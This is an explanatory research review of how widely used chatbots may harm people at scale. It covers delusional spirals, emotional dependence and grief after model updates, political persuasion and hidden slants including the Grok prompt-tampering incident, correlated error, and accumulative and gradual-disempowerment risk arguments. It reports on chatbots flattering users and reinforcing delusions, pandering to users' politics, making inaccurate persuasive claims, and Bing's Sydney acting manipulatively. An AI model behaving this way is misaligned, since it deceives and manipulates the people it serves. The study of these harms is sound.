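*DelusionEval* (2026) gives newer models 677 conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals and compares the new replies with the originals. The newer models still showed behaviours associated with these spirals, so the problem did not come entirely from one unusually flattering model. The comparison can't show how the users' lives would have gone with a different chatbot.

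The choice of model still makes a large difference. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had another model play a troubled or conspiratorial user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. On ChatGPT's own interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, including flattery and reinforcing delusions. GPT-5 also suggested outside help more often as the conversation went on, while GPT-4o suggested it less often after the fourth turn.

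Neither test shows what happens to people, because one replays user messages that stay the same whatever the chatbot says, and the other uses a simulated user, who can't become ill. If GPT-4o caused psychosis on a large scale, cases among its users should have fallen after OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025. Hospital records linked to data on chatbot use could help test this. According to Moore and colleagues, researchers have found 38 patients in psychiatric notes whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. Like a count of news stories, though, this count is hard to interpret without something to compare it with.

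### Attachment, addiction or a strong habit

Psychologists also disagree about how to classify heavy users' bonds with chatbots. In December, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reported on a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that covered 12 original studies, ten of them peer-reviewed. The review concluded that existing studies don't show that bonds with chatbots or robots amount to true attachment or to a distinct behavioural addiction.

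Attachment here means wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, feeling safer exploring the world because of them, and suffering when apart from them. Enjoying a chatbot's company every evening doesn't meet that standard. Addiction also requires more than frequent use, such as losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm.

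The reviewers, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, have a good point about sloppy labels. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a separate review of research on problematic AI use, also found that researchers use words such as "dependency", "overreliance" and "addiction" interchangeably. But a lack of proof in 12 studies is weak evidence that attachment and addiction don't occur. The studies included physical robots as well as chatbots, and the reviewers say their list isn't exhaustive, partly because their search records didn't survive.

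Some evidence points the other way. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* presents attachment as a good framework for explaining people's bonds with AI companions. The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot* (2026) describes how the university's researchers compared Reddit posts with six components of behavioural addiction. Some users couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, or said it had damaged their work or relationships. One reported chest pain when they weren't chatting. These posts suggest that some people have something like an addiction, though people without a problem have little reason to post about their chatbot use.

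The label may not matter much for measuring harm. Lena is emotionally dependent if the chatbot has crowded out her friends, whether or not a psychologist would call her attached or addicted. So the "emotional dependence" score in the OpenAI and MIT trial doesn't directly measure the harm. It reflects how much people need the chatbot and how upset they are without it, and someone could score highly while keeping all their friends.

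### Grief after a company changes a model

Companies sometimes change or withdraw a chatbot that people rely on, which gives researchers a rare chance to study the effects. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two such changes. The first came in February 2023, when Replika suddenly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. The second was OpenAI's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

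The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Many users described the chatbot as "gone" or said it had become "someone else". Of the posts about this loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT one also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These results are better evidence of cause and effect than the link between heavy use and loneliness. Users didn't choose the date of the update, so it's unlikely that thousands of them became unhappy that month for unrelated reasons. But the researchers counted posts, and a forum can also become more negative because upset people come to it while contented users stay away. The people who post there are probably heavier users than average, and the study had no clinical assessments. De Freitas expects ordinary users to react too, but less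 strongly.

Some of the distress depends on how people understand the change. *[Paper] What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?* summarises an MIT Media Lab study of five online communities where many users thought of their companion as separate from the company that hosted it. They could therefore believe the companion still existed somewhere after an update and blame the company for keeping them apart.

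De Freitas doesn't think attachment to an AI is bad in itself, and says it can make people more resilient. But he sees it as dangerous because it makes users vulnerable to what the company does. A single update can take a model away from everyone who confides in it at once. Users' attachment also makes a harmful model harder to fix. Toning down GPT-4o's flattery probably protected some users from delusions, but it took a source of comfort away from others.

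## Can a chatbot's slant shift the opinions of a population?

A chatbot that leans slightly towards one party probably won't change how any particular person votes. But if tens of millions of people ask it about politics, it could change enough votes to matter in a close election.

A chatbot can be slanted because a political campaign told it to argue for a candidate, because it picked up a subtle bias in training that its developer never intended, or because its owner changed its instructions to favour a view. Researchers have mostly studied chatbots told to persuade, but most people who ask a chatbot a political question presumably aren't using one of those.

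Many people use chatbots for political information. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election and found that the equivalent of 13% of eligible voters had done so. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered US voters, 15% planned to use them this way, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, chose candidates for his local school board by giving a chatbot an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asking who best matched his values (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

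### How an accurate answer can be slanted

Suppose Elena's town is voting on a tax rise to pay for a tram line, and she asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot could tell her what the tram will cost each household but not how many people would ride it. It could call the tax a burden on families or an investment in the town. It could leave out that the bus company plans to close its busiest route next year, which might have decided her vote. If she asks for help with a letter to the local paper, it could finish her sentence "The tram would be" with "a waste of money".

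A chatbot can therefore influence Elena through which facts it chooses, how it frames them, what it leaves out and what wording it suggests, even if everything it tells her is true.

### Chatbots told to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and had 19 models argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. On average, the models moved them 9.4 points towards the position argued for, compared with people who had no such conversation.

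A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on elections instead, in a *Nature* study published the same day. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, gives the main results:

| Election | Participants | Shift among people who opposed the candidate |
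|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | About 2,300 | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

The American effect may be smaller because people already had firm opinions about Trump and Harris, but it is still large for politics. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point and report that about a third of the chatbots' effect lasted a month.

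In both studies, the chatbots persuaded people mainly with facts. Lin and colleagues found that their chatbots became much less persuasive when barred from using facts. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values, and supplying a lot of information worked best.

An automated fact-checker rated 81% of the claims in the UK experiments as accurate, but Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that almost 30% were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions. The false claims seem to be a side effect of making so many claims, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. In all three countries in the election study, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though all the chatbots had instructions to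 stick to the facts.

People are also bad at noticing inaccurate claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. In the same experiments, AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours researching them.

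The AI's advantage over human debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. So its advantage may have come from writing much more than the debaters, rather than from being wiser or more charming.

### Does persuasion depend on a model's size?

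If only the most powerful models could change minds, persuasion would be mainly a problem of capability. In the 2025 experiments, researchers tested this by comparing models of very different sizes and varying their training and instructions.

| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| 100 times the computing power | 3.19 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
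| Training open models' replies for persuasion | 2.32 |
| Instructions to supply facts, compared with just "be persuasive" | 2.29 |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.43 |

To train for persuasion, the researchers built a model that predicted how much each reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This works much like a preference model, but scores replies on persuasion instead of approval. The method raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

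Persuasiveness rose by 1.59 points with each order of magnitude of computing power. The models covered more than four orders of magnitude, so this adds up to more than 6 points between the smallest and the largest. But among the models that companies had trained themselves, the larger ones weren't reliably more persuasive. GPT-4o's March 2025 version beat both GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are thought to be considerably larger.

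This makes persuasion partly a problem of reach. A routine update could make a company's most popular chatbot several points more persuasive without making it any better at writing software or finding security flaws, and the company might not notice. The more persuasive GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the August version's. It dates from the same month as GG, the version OpenAI restored after the flattery scandal.

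### Slants that users don't know about

Participants in the election experiments knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave their participants no such warning. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans use a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to end. Most treated it like a search engine and began by asking what the topic was. In another task, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans, and could change their budget after discussing it with the chatbot.

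The slanted chatbots changed how people divided the budget even when the slant went against their party. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot shifted an average of 5.7% of the budget away from education and gave 5.5% more to veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot took 6.6% away from public safety and gave 5% more to education. These are big changes for conversations that averaged about five exchanges.

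The chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques whatever their slant, but they framed the choice differently. The conservative chatbot talked more about security, for example, and the liberal one more about fairness. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested framing more directly by controlling the content and giving 336 people either a neutral chatbot or one that framed US defence spending around particular values. The framing alone changed people's budget choices.

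These slants were deliberate, and an accidental one would probably be weaker. Still, the neutral chatbot in the Fisher experiment also moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal side on two topics that liberals tend to support. The model may have been biased, or both groups may have liked the ideas once they learned what they were.

A study in *PNAS Nexus* provides better evidence about ordinary answers. The researchers looked at the summaries that popular chatbots write when asked simple questions about historical events, according to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026). Reading these summaries could change people's social and political opinions, although nobody had told the chatbots to persuade anyone. Dolan (2026) reports in PsyPost that this happened even when the summaries were factually accurate.

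A model can also misjudge the politics of a country it knows less about. Before Japan's general election on February 8, 2026, researchers asked five models from three American companies which party various invented voters should support. Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, APARC, reports that the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters. The researchers attribute this to the information the models could access. The experiment shows that rival companies' models can all lean the same way, but it didn't test whether real voters would follow the advice.

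### When a chatbot finishes the sentence

Mor Naaman's research group at Cornell has tested whether suggested wording can change what people think as well as what they write. In an early experiment led by Maurice Jakesch, more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Waldron reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that people with a slanted writing assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people without one. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

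The first of these results is that people express a narrower range of views. Suppose 1,000 people each write a paragraph about social media, and 300 of them would defend it if they wrote alone. With an assistant that favours social media, 600 of the 1,000 would defend it. Someone who read all the paragraphs would then get a very different impression of public opinion, even if they had never used the assistant.

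The group's larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, covers two experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, people moved about half a point towards the assistant's view on a five-point scale, even if they didn't accept the suggested text. Most noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own attitude.

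Half a point out of a possible four equals 12.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This is as large as the effects of chatbots told to persuade, though the questions and comparisons differ. One possible explanation is that people have to think of reasons for a position while they write, and the assistant supplies reasons for only one side. People also normally use autocomplete to save effort, so they may be less wary of it than of a campaigner.

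Text written by a chatbot can also shift how much people stereotype. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose personality traits for male and female characters, first on their own and then with descriptions written by GPT-3.5. Descriptions that fit gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped. Descriptions that went against the stereotypes reversed the pattern, so the descriptions did more than give people permission to say what they already thought.

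### Do warnings help?

Noticing a slant doesn't seem to protect people much. In the budget experiment, 54% of those with a slanted chatbot correctly said it was biased, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that it influenced them less. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest difference. People who said they knew more than average about AI were somewhat less affected on a few measures, but the researchers didn't randomise AI knowledge, so these people might have differed from the rest in other ways.

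Naaman's group warned people about the writing assistant's possible bias, but this didn't meaningfully reduce the effect. Warnings about flattery mostly failed too, though these results don't show that warnings never work.

A more partisan warning did work, though only partly. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most economists consider a misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation. Among participants who received no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who had first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party and seen a photo of Sam Altman with one of that party's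 politicians.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who were warned that the chatbot favoured the other party wrote more and argued more. Such a warning gives people a side to defend, while a general note that a model might be biased gives them nothing in particular to argue with. But the chatbot in this experiment was meant to correct mistakes, so a warning that makes people resist propaganda can also make them resist good information. Politicians also have an incentive to call any inconvenient chatbot biased.

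### One change to Grok's instructions

Researchers in these experiments had to recruit people and assign them a slanted chatbot, but the owner of a popular chatbot can slant it for all its users by editing the system prompt.

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that this went on for a few hours, and that one of the conversations began with a question about a baseball player's statistics. According to SpaceDaily, when a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the topic, it replied that its creators had instructed it to address the subject.

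xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out. The company has a review process for prompt changes, but somebody had got around it, according to the statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok around the clock. Those measures didn't end the problem. In July 2025, xAI reversed another set of changes to Grok's prompt after the chatbot gave racist responses.

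A few lines of text changed the model's behaviour for everyone who used it on X, without retraining it or making it more capable, and removing those lines reversed the change. If a newspaper owner tries to slant the coverage, reporters and editors might object or resign, which a chatbot can't do.

There is no good estimate of how many opinions Grok changed in those few hours, and the number could be close to zero. The change was so clumsy that people noticed it at once, and bringing up South Africa in replies to baseball fans isn't very persuasive. Someone who wanted to influence people would do better with an instruction that applied only to relevant questions, such as one to mention the cost whenever a user asks about a particular policy. Publishing the prompt makes this kind of change easier to catch if the published version is the real one, but it doesn't reveal a slant that comes from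 training.

### Chatbots that correct or moderate people's views

The same methods can make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot used evidence to argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Participants began about 82% confident on average, and in one study of 1,290 people the standard version lowered their confidence by 11 points. The drop was 13 points among people whose theory was labelled false or mostly false. A chatbot that couldn't use facts was ineffective.

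The economics experiment is similarly encouraging. About a third of the people who strongly believed a misconception gave it up completely after three rounds with ChatGPT, without any warning about bias.

Chatbots may also be better at making people less certain than at making them more extreme. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a randomised experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 weakened participants' political attitudes but failed to strengthen them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a GPT-4.1 chatbot presented itself as a supporter of one party or the other and agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue. Conversations reduced polarisation when the chatbot's position went against what participants expected of its party, for example if a Democrat met a "Republican" chatbot that agreed with them about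 immigration.

In these studies, the researchers told the chatbot what to do. Without such instructions, a chatbot may adapt to the user's views instead. In *AI Pandering*, AI-simulated users who did not state their ideology talked to chatbots about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

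This fits the earlier finding that flattering chatbots make people's political attitudes more extreme, but it is hard to reconcile with the result that GPT-4 can't strengthen attitudes. The topics, instructions and chatbots differed, so both results could be right. If they are, the same popular chatbot would correct some people's mistakes and confirm other people's, depending on how they ask.

### From one point to 300,000 votes

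Imagine an election with 150 million voters, a fifth of whom use the same model to learn about it. If its slant moves those users by an average of one percentage point towards a candidate, then:

*150,000,000 × 20% × 1% = 300,000 votes*

The 300,000 votes are 0.2% of all the votes. If the people who cast them would otherwise have voted for the only other candidate, the gap between the two changes by 600,000 votes, because one candidate loses each vote that the other gains. That wouldn't matter in a landslide, but it could in a close race.

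The model doesn't have to be especially persuasive to shift a population's opinions. A campaign chatbot that moved people 15.9 points, the estimated effect of the most persuasive combination in the UK experiments, would gain the campaign about 240,000 votes if it reached 1% of voters. The mildly slanted model would move more votes because it has 20 times the audience. Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers studying digital persuasion focus too little on how many people see a message.

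But the 300,000 depends on some demanding assumptions, including that the slant pushes people in the same direction. If the model moves 60% of its users one point towards one candidate and 40% one point towards the other, the net gain is only 60,000 votes. If it panders equally to both sides, the net gain is zero, though voters may become angrier with each other.

The change in opinion also has to last until people vote, and then affect how they vote. In the US election experiment, the largest shift was 3.9 points on an attitude scale, and News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one person in 25 said their voting intention had changed. Those numbers are close, but both come from what people told researchers, not from votes cast. Someone who lives in a safe seat or forgets to vote can also change their mind without affecting the result.

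Finally, nothing else can cancel the shift out. Voters hear from friends, newspapers and both campaigns, and a rival chatbot might lean the other way. The Japanese experiment is a reason not to count on the rival, because all five models there made the same recommendation. (Errors that everyone shares don't average out the way independent ones do.)

A fifth may also be too high. In the May poll, 15% planned to use any chatbot for political information. If that share of voters used the model, the result would be 225,000 votes. But the 15% wouldn't include people who ask about history or taxes without thinking of it as political research, and the Yale study suggests those answers can affect them too.

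### Do laboratory effects survive in ordinary life?

The strongest reason to doubt these numbers is that the experiments paid people to talk about politics. A typical conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes. Most people wouldn't choose to argue with a chatbot about policy for that long, and those who would may already have strong opinions. Outside the laboratory, people can leave or look something up, and political opponents can reply.

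The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the 2026 experiments 5 to 10 months after their conversations and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, the AI was much better than professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to charity, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new donation.

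If a one-point shift faded at the same rate, only 42,000 of the 300,000 votes would remain. So a one-point shift that lasts until election day seems high for a single conversation with an accidentally slanted chatbot. It isn't high for a chatbot told to persuade, where the figure is 1.9 points, but far fewer people would have that conversation.

However, people who use a chatbot every week have many conversations with it, and this is what persuasion drift is about. Suppose each weekly conversation moves a person one point in the same direction, and 80% of any accumulated shift survives until the next week. That is about 38% a month, in line with the one-month follow-up in the UK. The shift just after each conversation would eventually level off at:

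*1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 points*

This is much more than one point, and it doesn't fade while the person keeps using the chatbot. The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because the tenth conversation is unlikely to move anyone as much as the first, and few people ask about the same issue every week. An experiment could check it by giving people chatbots with different slants for several months and letting them talk about whatever they like. The persuasion experiments here measured the effects of one or a few conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test repeated conversations.

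## Can small harms to many users add up to a catastrophe?

A slanted chatbot might move a weekly user's opinion by a few points. Röttger and colleagues think that reach alone can't plausibly turn effects like this into a catastrophe. Other researchers think small harms could accumulate until a society collapses or people lose control of it. Much of the disagreement is about how the harms combine.

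### Addition, thresholds and feedback

Some harms grow in proportion to the number of users. The hypothetical chatbot with 1.2 billion users seriously misled 120,000 people a week, at an average cost of $200 each. That comes to $24 million a week, or about $1.25 billion a year. This is a lot of harm, but it consists of millions of separate losses in many countries, and no society collapses because of it.

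Other harms appear only past a threshold. Suppose a city's emergency line can answer 1,000 calls a day and normally gets 900. A chatbot that flags possible heart attacks too readily adds 50 calls, and everyone still gets an answer. If the chatbot had four times as many users, it would add 200 calls, and 100 people a day wouldn't get through, some of whom may never have used a chatbot. Similarly, the slant that changed the election margin by 600,000 votes would decide the winner only if the race was closer than that.

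Feedback occurs when a model's effects on people influence later models. Suppose a chatbot makes its users slightly keener on private schools. Some of them write articles about education or vote for a government that rewrites the curriculum, and the next model trains on the resulting text. If training adds a one-point slant each time, and each model also passes on half of its total slant to the next, the slant levels off at:

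*1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 points*

But if each model passes on 120% of its slant, the total reaches about 26 points after ten models and keeps growing until something stops it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a real example of this loop but doesn't estimate how strong it is. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes called itself Sydney and became volatile, defensive and manipulative. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B, could then slip into a Sydney-like character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their chatbots to prevent it. But a mild slant is less obvious than Sydney's behavior, so it could return through training data without anyone noticing.

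### Many people at small risk

In 1985 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few at high risk. His example was Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk of having a baby with the condition, but were so numerous that they had half of the affected babies, while mothers aged 40 and over had 13%.

The same can happen with a chatbot. These figures are invented, for one with 10 million users:

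| Group | Users | Chance of serious harm | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 |
| Low risk | 9,900,000 | 0.1% | 9,900 |

A high-risk user is 20 times as likely to be harmed, but 83% of the cases are among low-risk users.

This affects how a company should reduce harm. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, John describes Rose's view that reducing small risks for many people often improves a population's health more than reducing large risks for a few. In the example, protecting every high-risk user completely would prevent 2,000 cases, while reducing everyone's risk by a quarter would prevent 2,975. The paradox is that hardly anyone would notice the benefit, because a low-risk user's chance of harm would fall only from 10 to 7.5 in 10,000.

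Rose's result depends on the numbers, though. If the high-risk users had a 20% chance of harm, they would account for two thirds of the cases. Emotional dependence may be similarly concentrated, since a small number of ChatGPT users had a disproportionate share of emotional conversations. A political slant can affect anyone who asks about politics, so its effects are probably more spread out.

The result also covers only the total of separate harms. It shows how a chatbot that seems safe to nearly all of its users could harm 11,900 people, but 11,900 separate cases still aren't a catastrophe.

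### When everyone gets the same wrong answer

*Correlated error* is the same mistake made for many people at once because they all consult the same model. Suppose 1,000 shops each ask an adviser how much demand will grow next year, and a typical forecast is 10 percentage points too high or too low. If the shops use 1,000 different advisers whose mistakes are independent, most of the mistakes cancel out. The typical error of the average forecast is then:

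*10 / √1,000 ≈ 0.32 points*

If 1,000 shops each ask a different adviser, and the advisers' errors are independent and typically 10 points, the average forecast is typically off by about 0.3 points. If every shop asks the same chatbot and gets the same forecast, the average is off by the full 10 points. Even with a correlation of 0.1 between the advisers' errors, the average is typically off by 3.2 points, so 1,000 advisers are about as accurate as ten independent ones.

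Correlation between mistakes doesn't change how many to expect, but it can push the total past a threshold. Suppose each of 1,000 shops has a 5% chance each year of ordering so much stock that it goes bankrupt, and the local bank can survive 100 bankruptcies a year. With independent advisers, about 50 shops fail each year, almost always between 30 and 70, and the bank survives. With one shared adviser, the average is still 50 a year, but no shop fails in 95 years out of 100, and in the other five all 1,000 fail and so does the bank.

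Real chatbots don't give everyone the same answer, so this example exaggerates. Flattery also tends to push people in different directions, because it depends on what each user already thinks. A false claim about medicine or finance that a model learned in training is more likely to lead many users to make similar errors.

Some researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. The usual worry is that a shared algorithm works well until something unexpected happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even in normal conditions and when it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

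In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same list.

A simple example has three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own staff rank them correctly half the time and otherwise put them in a random order. The algorithm ranks them correctly 53% of the time and otherwise also puts them in a random order. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

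| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.7 | 63.3 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, each gets 63.3, which is less than the 63.5 each would get if both relied on their staff. When the firms share a list, the one that picks second has to take the second name, even if the list is wrong, whereas ranking separately gives it a chance to spot a good candidate the first firm missed.

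The loss in this example is under half a percent, so it isn't a disaster. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But individuals can be seriously harmed even when the average loss is small. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that a candidate whom the shared algorithm ranks low may be rejected everywhere.

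### Can reach alone cause a catastrophe?

Röttger and colleagues state their view of severity briefly, while comparing reach with frontier capabilities. Their claim concerns the biases of a single model. It excludes the effects of AI in general, such as job losses, and the use of models in hospitals or power grids. Within those limits, the claim is quite plausible. It is less clear what happens when harms involve thresholds and feedback, or when several kinds of harm occur together.

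The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has developed one account of how this could go wrong. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, is concerned with existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a decline in humanity's potential from which it can't recover. Most discussions of AI imagine a sudden event of this kind, such as a superintelligent system taking over. On Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some triggering event causes a collapse. The argument has five steps:

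1. Many different AI systems cause local problems.
2. The problems spread, because economies, governments and armies depend on each other.
3. They make each other worse. A government that increases surveillance might provoke resistance, for example, and respond with more surveillance.
4. Society becomes less able to correct itself, so new problems are more likely to add to the old ones.
5. Eventually even a modest shock causes failures that spread and can't be undone.

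Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation and fake content have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make the unrest worse. Governments can't coordinate a response because they are struggling with crises and broken infrastructure at home. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

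Much of the damage in this scenario comes from capabilities that a flattering chatbot lacks, such as being able to shut down a power grid or do 40% of people's jobs. Reach matters mainly because it makes society more fragile, so a blackout leads to a collapse when a more trusting country might have recovered. The scenario therefore shows how harm from reach could make a catastrophe more likely, but not that reach alone could cause one.

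The first steps seem more plausible than the last. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is much more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere quickly, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered.

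The account also assumes that harms last long enough to accumulate. Kasirzadeh compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which is tiny. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, but most of the opinion change in the persuasion experiments had faded within 5 to 10 months. The comparison works better for actions people take because of a chatbot. Someone who divorces their husband on bad advice may stay divorced long after forgetting the conversation, and a law can stay in force after the people who voted for it have changed their minds.

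### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a different route, in which society may keep running smoothly but stops serving people. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, cultures and governments currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep it that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and boycotts, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
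3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can spread. A company can use its wealth to influence laws, for example, and the laws can make it wealthier.
6. If they all drift away from human interests, people could lose the ability to influence what happens or even to meet their basic needs.

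The second premise is easiest to see in government. A state that relies on taxes needs productive citizens, which gives it a reason to educate and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live off oil revenue, where governments can more easily ignore the public. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, other governments might also find the public easier to ignore. Police forces and armies that run on AI would also remove the chance that soldiers refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

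The argument relies most on its third premise, which depends on capability. AI has to be good enough to replace people in most jobs before governments and companies can do without them. Suppose a chatbot had five billion users but couldn't do anyone's job. It might influence how its users vote, which would weaken their deliberate control over the state, but the state would still need them as taxpayers and soldiers.

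Reach matters more in culture. People already use chatbots as friends and advisers and accept their suggested wording. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for human followers used to limit harmful ideas, since an idea that ruined the communities that believed it would tend to die out with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could sustain such an idea by repeating it to people and to each other.

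The JRC study's claim therefore holds up reasonably well for a single chatbot with ordinary faults. But Kasirzadeh's argument, like that of Kulveit and colleagues, requires only that reach weaken people's ability to respond while more capable systems cause the rest of the harm. That is compatible with what Röttger and colleagues say.

### Losing one decision or losing influence altogether

In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "disempowerment". One, which they call *situational disempowerment*, is the distortion of someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions in a particular situation. In their example, someone who wants to protect a forest from a plan to clear it is too busy to write to the council and asks a chatbot to do it, but the letter misstates their view. They are disempowered on this occasion, but they can still write another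 letter.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a structural and more permanent disempowerment, in which the council would no longer have any reason to read a person's letter, however well written.

Sharma and colleagues suggest how small harms to many users could add up to a catastrophe. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it, even if their work no longer reflects what they value. Much of a society's important work could then drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone. Harm to one person can also compound, because someone who acts on false beliefs may end up with a life that reflects those beliefs instead of what they wanted.

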